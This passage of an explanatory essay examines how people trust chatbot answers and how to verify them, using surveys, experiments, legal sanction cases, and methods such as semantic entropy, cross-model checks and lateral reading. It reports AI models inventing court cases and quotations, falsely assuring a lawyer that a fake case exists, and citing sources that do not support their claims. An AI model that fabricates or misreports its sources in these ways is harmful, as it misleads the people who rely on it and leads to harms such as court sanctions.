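| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Health apps | 54 | 11.3% | 58.5% |
| Voice assistants | 24 | 12.5% | 41.7% |

Chatbot users cross-checked and followed the information less often than users of search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Voice assistant users did both even less often, and health app users also cross-checked less often than chatbot users. Only 12 chatbot users cross-checked and 30 followed the advice, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 31% for cross-checking and 36% to 61% for following. The gap in cross-checking between chatbots and search engines is too large to be just chance, but the gap between chatbots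 and forums could easily be.

Even the gap with search engines is hard to interpret. The survey covered a year, and somebody who searches Google every week has many more chances to double-check than somebody who tried a chatbot twice. People who ignore a chatbot's answer also have no reason to check it, so the low rate of cross-checking doesn't necessarily mean that chatbot users were gullible. The median trustworthiness rating was 4 out of 5 for every source in the table.

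*Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior* cites a survey of 2,002 American adults, about a third of whom had used language models for health questions. Of those, 62% typically went to a search engine first, while 14% went to a model first. Respondents saw models as less useful and relevant than search engines, but also less biased.

Records of what people click on may be more reliable than their memories of what they did. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one. The summary may not have caused the whole difference, since Google tends to show one for questions that a short answer could settle. But people clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one, so hardly anyone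 would have noticed if the summary had misreported a source.

### Too much trust and misplaced trust

Not checking is sensible if the answers are good enough, so these figures alone can't show that people are making a mistake. They might trust a model too much, relying on it more than its record justifies. Or they might misplace their trust because they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A person who follows a model 80% of the time when it is right 80% of the time trusts it about the right amount, but may still accept some of its wrong answers and reject some of its right ones.

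*Beyond AI advice* (2026) has a formula that separates the two problems. Say you would be right with probability $p$ on your own, and the model is right with probability $m$. When the two of you disagree, you switch to the model's answer with probability $h$ if it is right and $w$ if it is wrong. If your errors are independent of the model's, you will end up right with probability

$$pm + p(1-m)(1-w) + (1-p)\,m\,h$$

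You end up with the right answer when you and the model are both right, when you rightly keep your own answer, or when you rightly switch to the model's. Suppose you are right 60% of the time and the model 80%. If you always switch, you are right 80% of the time, like the model. If you switch half the time at random, you are right 70% of the time. But if you switch to 80% of its right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones, you are right 82% of the time, which is better than either alone.

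If you can't tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, $h$ and $w$ are the same number $f$, and the formula becomes $p + f(m-p)$. More trust then helps if the model is more accurate than you and hurts if it is less accurate, but your final accuracy can never exceed the higher of $p$ and $m$.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell whether a language model's answer is right. Across their main experiments, 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the probability, hidden from participants, that the model assigned to each answer.

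In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in their probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, particularly on multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence of a general problem, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, so a participant who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

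Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. Participants lowered their estimates of the model's accuracy when an explanation began with "I am not sure", and lowered them less when it began with "I am somewhat sure". In the subset of cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

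But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who doubted the model's answer had only their own knowledge to help them find the right one.

### Following a chatbot that is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do when a chatbot is often wrong. They used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

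In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with equal confidence. People working alone got 46% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right on puzzles where it was accurate and 32% where it was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

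The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of themselves, and people working alone missed more than half the puzzles. Some of those counted as following the chatbot would therefore have made the same mistake without it. The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", but their figures don't show that people would have done better by ignoring the chatbot. Averaging people's scores when the chatbot was right (71%) and when it was wrong (32%) gives about 51%, higher than the 46% they managed alone. Assuming people kept behaving the same way, access to a chatbot would lower their scores only if it were right on fewer than about 36% of the puzzles. Participants with the chatbot were overconfident, at 77% on average, but so were people working alone, at 65%.

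The third experiment was designed to make people more careful. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often.

You can treat a person's decision to accept an answer as evidence that the answer is right, and calculate its likelihood ratio. The table includes a second experiment, in which some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. It also includes Bond and DePaulo's figures for people judging whether someone is lying.

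| Situation | Accepted if right or true | Accepted if wrong or false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, first experiment | 93% | 80% | 1.16 |
| Chatbot, 30-second limit | 67% | 72% | 0.93 |
| Chatbot, no pay or feedback | 88% | 80% | 1.10 |
| Chatbot, pay and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.60 |
| People judging truths and lies | 61% | 53% | 1.15 |

Most of these ratios are close to 1, so the experiments give much stronger evidence of misplaced trust than of too much trust. Pay and feedback helped considerably, but users of real chatbots rarely get immediate feedback. Nobody had warned the participants that the chatbot was unusually bad, and they may have been relying on their experience of better ones.

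### Are people better at judging other people?

The first and last rows of the table are similar, which suggests that people aren't much better at judging each other. But spotting a lie is different from spotting an honest mistake, and someone who can't read a liar's face might still notice a weak argument. Neither Steyvers's team nor Shaw and Nave gave participants a human adviser to compare with the model.

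*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes a more direct comparison, in which either a language model or another person tried to persuade participants of true or false claims. The benefit of arguing for a true claim was clearest for human persuaders, which suggests that listeners were somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones when a person was arguing. Listeners don't seem to have been detecting sincerity, because human persuaders did no better overall when they argued for their own initial answer.

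A helpful track record, however, increased the models' persuasiveness but not the people's. Participants apparently relied more on past performance when judging the models than when judging the people, which is sensible as long as past success predicts future success.

Knowing who was talking probably doesn't explain the difference. Nearly everyone who talked to a model realised this. But 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no difference to how often the person persuaded them. The way the models wrote may have mattered more. Their messages were about four times as long as the human ones, and Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length makes people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right.

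## Is asking the model again, or asking another model, a real check?

In early 2023, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for precedents that would stop a court from dismissing his client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. At least six of the court decisions it gave him did not exist. When he asked whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, ChatGPT replied that he could find the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases.

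Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) casts doubt on the usual story, in which a chatbot reassured a lawyer before he filed. Schwartz's first affidavit implied that he had asked ChatGPT about the cases before giving them to the court. He later wrote that he had asked only after the judge ordered an explanation, when he already suspected a fake, and that ChatGPT's answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the changing story as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz had also searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it, which was better evidence of whether the case existed than anything ChatGPT could tell him.

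Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the software company Vaquill. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In another case in the database, a court annulled a Quebec arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

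The count has tripled in under ten months, but this doesn't mean that models have become worse, because more people now use them for legal work and judges know what to look for. The database also omits invented cases that nobody noticed.

Some lawyers in these cases used a model to check for errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes a Louisiana decision from May 2026 about a lawyer who had Claude draft a brief. A law clerk found invented quotations in it. The lawyer told Claude about the errors and asked for corrections, but Claude invented more, and he filed the new version without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000.

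Asking within the same conversation is an especially weak check, because the model bases its next answer partly on its earlier one. Court records can't show how often asking again fails, because if a second question exposes a fake case, the lawyer deletes it before a judge sees it. To measure how well such checks work, researchers have to test them on questions with known answers.

### Asking the same question in a new conversation

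Suppose you ask a model in ten separate conversations when two countries signed a minor treaty. If it has learned the date, it should give the same one each time, perhaps in different words. If it is guessing, the dates will probably vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford turned this idea into a measurement called semantic entropy, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). It has three steps:

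1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the spread is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If all ten answers give the same date, the entropy is 0. If seven give one date, two give another and one gives a third, it is about 0.80. Ten different dates give about 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. Grouping answers by meaning keeps "Paris" and "It's in Paris" from counting as different answers.

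Farquhar's team tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. When they compared a random question that a model had answered correctly with one it had answered wrongly, the entropy was higher for the wrongly answered question 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 69% when they measured variation in the wording without grouping the answers, and 70% for a method closer to Schwartz's, in which they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". The models dated from 2023, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current ones.

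You can do a rough version of this check by hand by asking the question again in three or four new conversations, with any memory feature turned off. How much you learn depends on how consistently the model repeats the error. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability $q$ each time, the chance that three more attempts all repeat it is $q^3$. For an invented detail that comes up half the time, this is about 13%, so you will probably notice the error. For an error that comes up 95% of the time, it is 86%, so you will probably become more confident in the wrong answer.

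Repeated sampling therefore misses whatever a model gets wrong consistently. A model that learned a popular misconception from its training text may repeat it in every conversation, with an entropy of zero. Farquhar's team said explicitly that their method was not meant to catch this. A chatbot that searches the web can have the same problem, since it may find the same bad page every time. Varied answers also aren't always a sign of error. If you ask for a good novel about the sea, ten different answers may all be right.

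### Asking it differently

In every prompt that Castel quotes, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for one side of the argument. He first told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more cases. Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, points out that models are most likely to invent precedents when few real ones fit the request. A lawyer with a weak argument is therefore the most likely to receive fake cases.

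Schwartz could have opened a new conversation and asked neutrally whether bankruptcy affects the deadline. He could also have asked for cases in which it did not. If a model produces equally impressive precedents for both positions, the fact that it can produce them is no evidence for either. Asking both ways exposes answers that depend on what the user seems to want, but it can't show which answer is right. Real precedents may also conflict.

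Even trivial rewording of a question can expose errors. In Kelly and colleagues' tests from November 2026, when a leading model failed any of four nearly identical versions of a puzzle, it usually failed only one. Someone who tried a second version would often have seen the model solve it differently and known that something was wrong. But people find those puzzles easy, and a model with a false belief about medieval history may repeat it however many times the question is reworded.

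A stricter test is to ask about a statement and its opposite in separate conversations. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give the example of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and you can tell without knowing any arithmetic. If it accepts only the false one, its answers are consistent, so the test doesn't detect the error.

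The researchers tried this on 15 downloadable models, after correcting for the models' general tendency to answer yes. When two models both accepted a false statement, they also both accepted its true opposite in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the set of questions. The test would have caught those errors but not the rest. It becomes less useful as models become more consistent, because a model trained never to contradict itself can still be wrong, and the test would miss nearly all of its errors.

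### Asking how sure it is

You could also ask the model for the probability that its answer is right. This helps only if the probabilities it gives are related to how often it is right. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% for each of 100 answers, and 70 are correct. You can then treat its "90%" as 70%, but only if you have checked enough answers to know the actual rate.

A model's confidence figures may help you decide what to look up first even if they are badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 95% for most of its claims and 60% for two of them. If its claims with lower figures are usually wrong more often, those two are worth checking first, even if neither percentage is accurate. If it gives 95% for every claim, the figures don't help you choose.

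The number a chatbot gives for its confidence is also generated text, and may not match the probability the model computed internally for its answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that these internal probabilities, which most users never see, separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people could by reading the models' explanations.

Models also vary enormously in how willing they are to admit ignorance, as Artificial Analysis' guess rates showed. A model that rarely declines to answer is a poor candidate for this check, although declining isn't the same as giving a confidence figure.

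### Asking a different model

A second model may still miss the first one's errors, though it seems a better check than asking the first again because it isn't continuing the same conversation. In 2025 Amir Mostafavi, a California lawyer, told an appeal court that he had "enhanced" his briefs with ChatGPT and then run them through other AI programs to look for errors. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated and fined him $10,000. Its opinion is reproduced in *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025).

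Mixon, the court's managing attorney, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the other programs were given properly formatted citations and had no way to detect that they were fake. That may be right, but the opinion doesn't record what Mostafavi asked the programs or what they replied. Mostafavi admitted that he had not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. The case is a good reason to read briefs before filing them, but it is weaker evidence about whether one model can detect what another has made up.

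*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurements of how often models make the same mistake. The first set covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, Stanford's public comparison of models. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second comparison, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

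Comparison with random picking makes shared errors look more surprising than they are, because test writers include tempting wrong options that two students who have never met would often both choose. Tempting options less easily explain why more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

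An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of those questions, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine. Agreement like that could also mean the answer key is wrong, so the key is worth checking.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The answer most of the 15 models chose was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors only partly explain this gap, since weaker models can also outvote a better one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the study takes as evidence that the models collectively "know" the answers. This evidence is weak if each question had four options, because at least one of 15 people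 guessing at random would then be right 98.7% of the time.

### How much a second opinion adds

Correlated errors are mistakes that several sources share, so that their agreement proves less than it seems to. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Suppose two models accept false statements with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and rises as they overlap. The chance that both accept the same false statement is

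$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false statements and a second accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5% of false statements. Researchers found an average correlation of 0.25 between models' text answers. With that correlation between their errors, both would accept about 2.1%, or four times as many. The second model would then repeat 21% of the first one's errors instead of 5%.

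This changes what you should believe when two models agree. If two sources each assert 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, like the source in the earlier example, a report from the first raises the probability of a claim from 10% to 50%. How much a report from the second raises it further depends on how independent the two sources are. The table assumes that the two sources' behaviour is equally correlated on true and false claims.

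| Second source | Likelihood ratio of its report | Claim becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 9 | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 2.8 | 74% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% |
| Repeats the first | 1 | 50% |

A second model is therefore worth asking, but its answer counts for much less than a second independent witness's. Adding more models helps less and less. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much independent information as two. Two independent reports of the strength in the table would raise a claim's probability from 10% to 90%, while nine would raise it to odds of about 43 million to one.

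Choosing an accurate second model seems to help more than the common suggestion of choosing one from a different company, because a model that makes few mistakes has fewer to share. When Gorbett's team compared readings of models' internal activity, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but they accepted the same false statements about as often. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of taking the readings and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

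What you show the second model probably matters too. In these experiments, both models judged the same fixed statements separately, but the researchers suspect that errors overlap more when one model judges text that another has written. If you want a second opinion on a date, it's better to ask for the date without including the answer you already have.

### Newspapers and witnesses

Human sources have the same problem. If ten newspapers print one Associated Press story, you have one report, plus whatever checking each editor did. A reader who counts ten confirmations makes the mistake in the bottom row of the table. But newspapers usually credit the agency, so an attentive reader can notice that the stories share an origin. When two chatbots repeat a false claim they learned from the same website, their answers usually don't show that they share a source.

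Witnesses can contaminate each other's accounts without meaning to. In a 2003 experiment by the psychologists Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan, the two people in each pair watched different films of the same event but believed they had seen the same one. Each film showed details that the other did not. After the partners discussed the event, 71% of them reported at least one detail that they could only have learned from the other person.

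Police try to question witnesses separately so that one account doesn't influence another. Asking a second model without showing it the first one's answer is a similar precaution, but the models still learned from much of the same public text, and some of them trained on text that other models wrote. Their answers are therefore less independent than the accounts of two strangers who saw a crash from opposite pavements.

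People are not always independent either. Two doctors may have learned the same outdated advice from the same textbook, and asking both would not reveal that the advice is outdated. But you can ask each doctor where they trained and what they have read. With commercial models, even an expert can usually only estimate the overlap from test results like Kim's.

### Finding the weak points

Asking the model again, or asking another model, is much more reliable for raising doubts about an answer than for settling them. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, however much the models have in common, but if they agree, both may be repeating the same mistake.

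These checks also take little time. Suppose a draft contains 100 factual claims, 10 of them false, and looking each one up takes several minutes. You ask about every claim again in new conversations, and the answer changes for 6 of the false claims and 9 of the true ones. Of those 15 claims, 40% are false, compared with 10% of the whole draft. By looking them up first, you could find 6 of the 10 errors in about an hour.

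The other 85 claims still include 4 false ones, or about 5%. The model repeats these 4 every time, and asking a second model may not expose them if it learned the same thing. If the claims were precedents in a legal brief, a lawyer who relied on this check alone would still send four bad ones to the judge.

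## How do you check a claim outside the model, and how much checking is it worth?

Schwartz's failed search for *Varghese* was better evidence than ChatGPT's assurance because he probably would have found a real decision. A check is useful if its result would probably be different if the claim were false. Nobody has time to look up everything they read, so it helps to have a quick way to check and a rule for when to use it.

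### Does chocolate improve memory?

In *SIFT for AI*, the digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield describes a class exercise about a news story that chocolate improves memory. Suppose you ask a chatbot about the story and it replies that eating chocolate does improve memory. It says that a recent journal study showed this, that the active ingredients are cocoa compounds called flavanols, and that a long trial in older people also found a benefit. It recommends a few squares of dark chocolate a day.

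You can check the answer in six steps:

1. Split it into separate claims.
2. Mark the claims that the conclusion depends on.
3. Open the page cited for each marked claim.
4. Find the passage that is supposed to support the claim.
5. Ask whether the passage supports exactly that claim.
6. See what independent sources have found.

Marking the claims saves time, because you can skip the ones that make no difference. It also shows how much has to go right. If a conclusion needs five claims to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance, the conclusion has only a 77% chance:

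$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

The link in a chatbot's answer often goes to a page about a study instead of the study itself. In Caulfield's exercise, it went to Study Finds, a website that summarises research, and participants had to click through to the journal article. The article was recent and published in a journal, not just as a preprint, but its highlights mentioned flavanols, not chocolate.

For the claim about older people, an independent search leads to COSMOS, a large American trial of cocoa extract capsules. One part followed 2,262 people for three years and found no effect on overall cognition. Another, with 3,562 people, found no clear improvement in memory across the whole group after a year, although people with poorer diets did improve. Mars, the chocolate company, helped fund the trial.

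| Claim | Does the advice need it? | What you find |
|---|---|---|
| There is a recent journal study | No | True |
| It showed that chocolate improves memory | Yes | Its highlights mention flavanols, not chocolate |
| Cocoa contains flavanols | Yes | True |
| A long trial in older people found a benefit | Partly | The trial used capsules, and the results were mixed |
| A few squares a day provide enough | Yes | The chatbot gave no source |

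The evidence is about flavanols, and nothing you found connects it to a few squares of chocolate. This doesn't rule out that chocolate affects memory.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions that people tend to treat as one when they see a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The chocolate study exists but doesn't support the claim. COSMOS might be adequate for a seventy-year-old considering flavanol capsules, but not for a student revising for an exam.

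A real source can contradict the claim a model cites it for. Western University's *AI and Disinformation* describes a test using an anecdote in which a famous scientist keeps proposing explanations for a magic trick and the magician disproves each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the two men as the physicist Richard Feynman and the magician James Randi, and named Feynman's friend Al Seckel as the source, without a link. Seckel's account is on Feynman's official website, but in it Feynman works out one trick by thinking aloud and solves another on a later visit in under three minutes. Someone who confirmed only that Seckel had written about the two men would have believed the wrong story.

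### How often do citations hold up?

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, a tool built at Stanford that automates most of these steps for medicine. A language model writes questions from medical texts, and the model being tested answers in two or three sentences with web addresses for every fact. A language model then splits the answer into separate medical facts, and the tool compares each one with the cited pages. In the version that *Nature Communications* published in 2025, about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support in its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. GPT-4o is now old, but the result shows why working links are weak evidence that an answer is right.

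Some links don't lead to the right page. In the Tow Center's 2025 test, several AI search tools made up web addresses. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, tools also cited copies of articles on other websites instead of the originals, even when the publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company. A copy may be accurate, but it may lack a correction the publisher made later.

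A list of genuine sources can still be a poor selection. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists examined an AI-written survey of research on cross-education, the effect by which training one arm strengthens the other. Of the survey's 62 citations, 52 were to sources that are free to read. Some were early drafts that differed from the final papers, several works appeared more than once, and two citations led only to topic pages, so the specialists couldn't tell which articles were meant. You couldn't learn from opening the links that a better paper was behind a paywall.

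A source can also exist and be fake. Sharp's *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills* recounts how a team at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania in 2024 and described it in two preprints. The team thanked a colleague at Starfleet Academy and wrote near the start that the whole paper was made up. Chatbots still described the disease as real, as did a peer-reviewed article that cited one of the preprints. The journal retracted the article over its authors' objections. Sharp, a physicist by training, warns against copying a reference from a paper you trust without opening it, and admits she has done so herself.

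### Leaving the page

Opening a source doesn't help much if you can't tell whether to trust it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students assess unfamiliar websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the site, studying its design, text and description of itself, all of which the site's owner controls. The fact-checkers left almost at once, opened new tabs to see what other people had written about the organisation, and reached better conclusions in less time.

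In one task, students, historians and fact-checkers compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics with one from the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the College is a small group that split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Their names and websites look equally respectable. Most students thought the College was more reliable, many historians couldn't decide, and every fact-checker chose the Academy.

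Wineburg and McGrew called the fact-checkers' method lateral reading, which means judging a source by leaving it to see what others say about it and its claim. A media literacy blog at Oregon State University quotes Wineburg's description of it as "using the web to read the web". Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, turned it into a routine for students:

- **Stop** before you read on or share.
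- **Investigate** the source.
- **Find** better coverage of the same claim.
- **Trace** quotations, pictures and claims to their original context.

Caulfield tried each technique on hundreds of examples and cut any step he could. To investigate an organisation, for example, students search for its web address and the word "wikipedia".

Students can learn lateral reading fairly quickly. Wineburg and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons on it in government classes in an American school district. Among 499 students, those who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources than those in similar classes without them. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, and the students judged websites, not chatbots' answers.

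A chatbot's answer doesn't fit the routine perfectly, because looking up the company that made the chatbot tells you little about a particular sentence. You have to investigate the pages the chatbot cites instead. For years, Caulfield told people who asked for an AI version of SIFT that SIFT already was one. He later changed his mind and now teaches three moves, which he calls "get it in, track it down, follow up". You give the claim to a chatbot that can search the web, follow its links to the original source, and then ask for something more useful than its first answer. In one follow-up, he asks for a table that sets the evidence for a claim beside the rebuttals and rates its strength. He often doesn't read the first answer, because its main purpose is to supply material for the next one.

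Such a table is a good list of things to look up. A student who had never heard of flavanols probably wouldn't think to ask whether sugar cancels out the effect of the bitter taste. But the table isn't itself a check, since the model that made the claims also wrote it. On his project page, Caulfield calls AI "a portal, not a portrait". He dates the new method to March 2026, and his evidence for it so far is mainly that his workshops went well, which is much weaker than the evidence for lateral reading.

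*In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, argues that independent corroboration is hard to find because everything visible on the internet was already in the training data. This is a problem if the page you find is the source of the model's error, but not if you want to know whether the model reproduced a good source accurately. The text of a law is still the right place to check a claim about the law, even if the model trained on it. The piece is more persuasive about search engines, because the summary at the top of the results may come from another language model, and a reader who stops there may only have checked one model against another.

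### Explanations or original passages?

Letting a model read the sources and explain what they show would be quicker. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers. Eighty participants each judged 20 claims, half of them false. One group saw only the claims, another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those paragraphs.

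| What people saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

The explanations saved people a minute and a half per claim without lowering their overall accuracy. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had nothing to read. Some participants found the explanations convincing because they quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotations were wrong.

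One other group saw ChatGPT argue both for and against the claim, and another saw the paragraphs and the explanation together. Both groups were less likely to be misled when ChatGPT was wrong, but neither was more accurate overall than the people who saw only the paragraphs.

ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims in this experiment correctly with the paragraphs and only 59.5% without them. Current models would do better. If people read a better model's explanations in the same way, they would judge more claims correctly with explanations than with paragraphs whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, readers of its explanations would get 84% of claims right, compared with 78% for readers of the paragraphs. These figures are rough because each group had only 16 people, but they suggest that explanations are a reasonable choice when you have many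 minor claims to check, while the original paragraphs are safer when a single error would do serious harm.

Once you have checked a source, you can cite it instead of the model. *When is it acceptable to cite an LLM?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that if Claude cites a source for a claim, either the source is good and you should cite it, or it is bad and citing Claude adds nothing. One participant replied that citing a model is fine for casual purposes, such as a list of fun things to do in Toronto, and another answered that such lists are full of restaurants that don't exist. The argument against citing the model is persuasive for facts. But if a model chose all your sources, readers may want to know that, because they can check the papers you cite but not the ones the model left out.

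### Choosing a check that fits the claim

You can check many claims without a source. Redoing a calculation, for example, takes seconds and doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. Si and colleagues multiply 20 claims by 16 people by five groups and print the answer as 1,500, but the correct answer is 1,600. The error doesn't affect their results, but lateral reading about the researchers wouldn't have revealed it.

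Suppose a model tells you that borrowing £10,000 at 6% a year for five years will cost you £3,000 in interest. That is 6% of £10,000, five times over, which would be right if you repaid nothing until the end and the lender never charged interest on interest. If you repay in equal monthly instalments, with 0.5% interest each month, each payment is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.005}{1 - 1.005^{-60}} \approx £193$$

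Sixty payments come to about £11,600, so the interest is about £1,600. The model did the multiplication correctly but used the wrong numbers. Finding that mistake requires working the problem out from the beginning, because repeating the multiplication would give the same answer.

You can check code by running it, but a program that works on an ordinary file may fail on an empty one, so it is worth trying inputs that you expect to cause trouble and whose correct results you know. You can check a claim about a contract or a law by reading the clause or statute. When a claim depends on judgement that a document can't supply, the best check is to ask an expert. Heninger's message to a plasma physicist did more to settle the argument about solar storms than all the comments under the post. Experts' time is expensive, so it makes sense to settle what you can from documents first, then ask the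 expert one specific question.

### What a proof checker establishes

In mathematics, a check can be nearly conclusive. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable had found. The conjecture, which dates in its first form from 1884, concerns functions made of polynomials. If such a function stretches volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, the conjecture implies that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The counterexample, which appears in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, turns three numbers into three others:

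$$\begin{aligned} u &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ v &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ w &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{aligned}$$

The inputs $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ both give $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Anyone willing to work through the fractions can check this surprising part by hand, without trusting Claude or Alpöge. Confirming that the factor is the same everywhere takes more algebra, but free software can quickly show that the determinant measuring it is always −2.

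OpenAI's November 2026 disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is much harder to check. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges you need to travel between any two corners by the shortest route. A cube's diameter is 3, because opposite corners are three edges apart. Warren Hirsch asked whether a polytope with $n$ sides in $d$ dimensions always has a diameter of at most $n - d$. For a cube, which has six sides and three dimensions, that limit is also 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010.

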